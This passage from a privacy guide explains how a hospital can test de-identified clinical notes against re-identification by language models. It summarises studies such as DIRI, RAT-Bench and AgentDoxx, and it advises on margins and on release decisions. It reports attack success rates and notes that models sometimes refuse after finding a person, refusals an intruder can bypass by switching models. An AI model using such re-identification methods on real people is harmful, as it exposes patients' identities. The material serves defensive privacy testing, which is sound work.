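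Suppose the model gives four neighbourhoods probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and the patient lives in the second. The patient's score is the total down to the right answer, 50% + 30% = 80%. The hospital calculates this score for n patients and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For 95% confidence, the cutoff is the score in position

(n + 1) × 0.95, rounded up

With 300 patients, that is the 286th score. If that score is 93%, the candidate set for a new patient contains every neighbourhood whose running total is at most 93%. For a patient with the same four probabilities, the running totals are 50%, 80%, 95% and 100%, so the set contains the first two neighbourhoods.

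These sets will include the right answer at least 95% of the time, provided the new patients resemble the tested ones. But the 95% is an average, and most of the misses could be among rural patients. The guarantee also applies only to the attack the hospital tested. Huang and colleagues set the cutoff using an intruder with ten blog posts per author. When they applied it to an intruder with a single post, the sets contained the right author only 83.5% of the time.

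One proposed rule is to withhold or further edit any document whose set of candidates is smaller than a chosen minimum. This is sensible, but a large set can still contain one very likely candidate, so the hospital should also check the highest probability in the set.

### DIRI and later tests

In *DIRI*, Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024) used a language model to test three programs that remove identifiers from clinical notes: Philter and two neural networks, ClinicalBERT and BiLSTM-CRF. They started with 14.68 million reports from a New York hospital on 21,311 patients with heart failure.

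The researchers trained a pair of small models to match each patient's masked notes to a profile that could include a birth date, address and medical record number. With no masking, the models matched about 90% of patients correctly. ClinicalBERT protected patients best of the three masking methods, but the models still matched about 40% of patients when it had masked 5% of the text, and 9% when it had masked more than 20%. Random guessing among several thousand patients would almost never succeed.

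About half of the correct matches among heavily masked notes depended on quasi-identifiers. The models identified one patient from age, gender and city of origin because nobody else in the database shared all three. Many people in a large city might share them, so an intruder without the hospital's list of patients would find that match much harder to make.

The 9% also comes from unusually revealing notes. The researchers first used the earliest note for each patient, and their models matched only 5%, apparently before any masking. They then chose notes that contained more of the details in the profiles and gave the models more of each one. An intruder would also need those profiles and tens of thousands of masked notes for training. But the two models had only 125 million and 111 million parameters, and a current model could draw on far more knowledge about places. The result is now mainly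 of historical interest, because changes since 2024 could make the risk either higher or lower.

*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 anonymization programs by having a more capable language model try to re-identify people from the anonymized texts. The researchers generated the texts about invented people whose characteristics came from US census data. A person counted as re-identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, such as a name or address, or enough other details that fewer than five people in the country would match. The average risk across the programs was 44% when the identifiers appeared in a standard form and 69% when they didn't. These rates don't apply to ordinary notes, because the researchers selected people who were easy to single out and put identifying details in the texts.

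Krčo and colleagues also explain why the usual measure, the share of identifiers removed, can mislead. A program that removes the name of a large city from 99 notes but misses a village in the hundredth would score 99%, even though the village is the most revealing of the 100 names.

Two later papers use similar tests. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026) adapts *RAT-Bench* to Malaysia and tells the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to reason from a Malaysian context. In *PrivMeSA* (2026), a language model extracts details about emergency patients from messages, and the researchers count a re-identification when ten or fewer of 205,504 patients match those details.

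*PrivMeSA* leaves out visits where the model got a detail wrong, which can make the risk look higher. If the model makes a mistake in 20 of 100 visits and identifies the patient in 40 of the other 80, the identification rate is 50% when the 20 visits are left out and 40% when they are included. A hospital that uses this method should report both figures.

### How a test can mislead

A model may refuse to answer even after it has found the person, as some did in *AgentDoxx*, so a refusal can be mistaken for an inability to answer. Most of the models Staab and colleagues tested in 2023 didn't refuse, but newer ones may. The hospital should count refusals separately and repeat those cases with another model, because an intruder can also switch models.

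The test can also overstate the risk if the model saw the text during training, because it may recall the answer instead of inferring it. This is unlikely with unpublished notes, but it could happen if a hospital practises on a public dataset. If the model recognises a patient from old news reports, however, the hospital should count that as a real risk. In *AgentDoxx*, three openly available models identified between 15% and 28% of the interviewees without searching the web.

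Testing without web search usually underestimates the risk of identification. Kimi K3, one of those three models, made a confident identification for 39.4% of the transcripts with search and 12.3% without it. At least nine in ten of its confident answers were right in both cases, so removing search mainly reduced how many people it could identify.

A simple attack can work better than a more elaborate one. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, a simple comparison of words matched 97.3% of court records to the right profile. When a language model first extracted clues from each record, the share fell to 71.5%. The hospital should therefore try simple matching as well as a language model.

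It should also run the whole test on the unprotected notes. If the model can't find patients even there, its failure on the protected version shows little about the protection. Invented notes with known clues, such as the ferry steps, would provide another check. A failed match does not prove that a note is safe. About half of the lightly masked notes that the *DIRI* models matched wrongly still contained highly identifying details, such as an address or birth date, that any reader could have used.

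The hospital's records can be wrong too. If a patient has moved, the model may correctly identify the home described in the note, but the test will count the answer as wrong.

### Safety margins and expiry dates

A hospital can test a release only with models that exist at the time. On 143 of the *AgentDoxx* transcripts, GPT-4.1 Mini from April 2025 identified 42% of the people, while GPT-5.6 Terra from July 2026 identified 95% at its highest reasoning setting. This comparison exaggerates the general rate of progress, because the older model was small and the researchers had chosen transcripts in which at least one configuration could identify the person. But people will still be able to use the models of 2030 on a public file, and the ICO warns that retracting published data is "almost impossible".

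To account for better models, a publisher can ask someone who knows the city to read the tested notes and count the homes that fit every clue in each. This shows how far a model that understood all the clues could narrow down the location, though it leaves out clues that the reader misses and facts that become public later.

The hospital can also require a larger effective k than its usual minimum. If the minimum is 11, requiring 50 would still leave 12 or 13 candidates if a future model used a clue that fitted only a quarter of them. The hospital has to judge how large the margin should be, but it should be larger for HIV than for a sprained ankle.

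Expiry dates work better for restricted data than for public files. According to US government guidance quoted by the website HealthWorks Collective, HIPAA does not explicitly require an expert's certification to have an expiry date. A hospital can still set one and end a researcher's access if the data fails a later test. With a public file, an expiry date can stop new downloads but can't remove existing copies.

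The ICO recommends reassessing when new attacks appear, when related data become public, before new recipients get access, or when the purpose changes. In one of its examples, an authority releases yearly statistics about a programme three times but refuses the fourth request, because the programme has shrunk and news coverage has made its participants easier to identify. For Port Ellery, the release of a much stronger model or a newspaper story about asthma near the brewery would also be a good reason to test again.

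### Deciding what to release

The hospital should set its minimum effective k and its margin before seeing any results, so that it isn't tempted to adjust them to fit. If it changes the release after a test, it needs to test the new version on different patients, because the changes may protect only the patients in the first sample.

Detailed notes that are too risky to publish can still be acceptable for research if access is restricted. Ford and colleagues judge the risk of re-identification to be very low for de-identified notes in a secure environment. That judgement depends on the access controls as well as the text, so it doesn't apply to the same notes in a public file.

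| Test result | Decision | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Every tested group meets the minimum with its margin, and the model could find patients in the unprotected notes | Publish | Keep a record of the test and set a date to repeat it |
| Some patients fall below the minimum even without the notes | Coarsen the locations or other columns | Use larger areas, longer moves or wider age bands, then test again |
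| Patients fall below the minimum only when the notes are included | Drop the text | Publish a few coded facts instead, then test those |
| The release is still too risky, or the changes would ruin the research | Restrict access | Use a secure environment, with an expiry date and checks on results |
| Approved users could still recognise patients and cause serious harm, or the hospital can't provide secure access | Withhold | Run the analysis inside the hospital and release only checked results |
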